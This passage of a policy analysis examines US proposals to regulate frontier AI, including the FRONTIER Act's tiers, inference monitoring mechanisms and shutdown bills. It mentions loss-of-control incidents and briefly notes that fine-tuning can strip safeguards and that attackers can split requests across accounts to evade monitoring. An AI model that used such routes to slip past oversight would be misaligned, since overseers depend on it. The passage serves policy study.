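A bill before the US Congress combines both approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer's revenue and spending then determine how much it must do (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill as setting obligations according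 to what a system can do, but the bill's text contains no capability test for coverage. The table is based on the bill and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
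| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by an independent organisation that the government licenses |

The news site ArcaMax reported that an earlier draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in yearly revenue, which matches the state laws. The new test covers a start-up that has spent $2 billion of its investors' money but sold only $100 million of services. It still misses a company that spends as much but sells almost nothing. It would also reduce the duties of a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent only $800 million on AI in three years.

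In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to research investment spares smaller innovators. But even the bottom tier only includes companies with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations, so the bill has the same gap for efficient small models as the state laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to replace the compute trigger, while the FRONTIER Act keeps it and adds a second test.

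The bill handles some later changes to a model better than the state laws do. Releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a new feature can count as a substantial modification and require a new report. That partly addresses derivatives and agents, but only through the original developer. The bill also counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident even if no one is killed or injured, so a case like the Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify if the model was above the threshold.

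The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. This power is far stronger than any in the state laws, but it applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against a small model, however dangerous.

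The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would review the numbers at least every two years and would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. The limit is odd because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch dangerous models. Congress would have to pass another law to bring in smaller models. The July version would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and could stop states from extending similar duties to developers of smaller models.

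The bill has not passed. According to Saxena, Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the House might vote in December on a package that included the bill. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also widen incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. If Congress hasn't passed the bill by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

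### Duties when people run a model

The remaining option is to regulate inference. A company that runs models for customers could verify customers' identities, record heavy use, look for signs of misuse and cut off dangerous accounts. EvolutionaryScale's filtered service for the larger ESM3 models is one example.

Ansari surveyed 20 such mechanisms in September 2026. Some monitor what people do with models, some verify claims about how a model runs, and others enforce limits. One checks whether a model's written reasoning gives humans a useful view of what the model is doing. Using evidence from four large providers, Ansari found that the basic technology for 15 of the 20 was already in commercial use.

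That figure is less encouraging than it seems, because a mechanism gets the top rating if a major provider uses the underlying technology, even if nobody has turned it into a reliable way to enforce a law. The ratings also apply only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill and resources. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a company with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls in the surrounding service may remain.

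The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Ansari alone rated all twenty mechanisms, and a second person rated seven of them. They agreed on five, and the second person was one step more cautious on the other two. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven mechanisms, neither number is very informative.

Duties of this kind suit commercial agents and heavy use of inference, because a provider can see both. The duties apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. A government can't use them to identify a dangerous model before anyone runs it, but they could reveal an attack in progress, which no training threshold can do.

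Rules for inference are harder to administer than rules for training. Ansari notes that identity checks on training involve a few large customers with long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them automatic. An attacker can spread requests across many accounts. Monitoring individual questions also intrudes on privacy far more than recording the size of a training run. Small providers would have to pay for the checks too.

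The largest gap is local use. Ansari's ratings cover commercial providers, and he treats open-weight models run on private computers as a limit on the mechanisms' reach. A similar gap exists inside an AI company, where the developer is also the provider and no outsider monitors use.

Two American proposals from 2026 would regulate some of this activity, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down, for example by stopping users' access. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September after the Hugging Face attack, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for organisations that use agents on how to track them, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Developers can't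 shut down copies that people have already downloaded, and guidelines are unlikely to influence someone who builds an agent for crime.

### Which proposal closes which gap

The table compares the proposals with the five gaps. "Developer's own" means that a rule covers work by the original or regulated company but not by outsiders.

| Proposal | Efficient small models | Specialised biology models | Heavy use of inference | Outsiders' fine-tuning | Agent software | Main new weakness |
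|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold, or top 10 to 20 models | No | No | No | No | No | Coverage depends on rivals' secret figures |
| Ord's second threshold, such as 10^24 | Partly | No | Mostly | No | No | Covers many small developers |
| MIRI's limits, 10^22 to 10^24 | Mostly, for now | Largest only, unless exempt | Partly | Only very large runs | No | Very hard to check |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if tested | No | Only if tests allow for it | Only if tested | Only if tested | Voluntary and secret; someone must choose what to test |
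| Number of users | If popular | Rarely | If popular | If popular | If popular | No warning before release |
| Company spending alone | Large companies only | Not its aim | Large companies only | No | Developer's own | Misses small firms and modified open-weight models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | No | No | No | Partly, through the original developer | Developer's own, partly | Officials can only raise the thresholds |
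| Duties when people run a model | On commercial services | On commercial services | On commercial services | On commercial services, partly | On commercial services | Misses private use of downloaded models |
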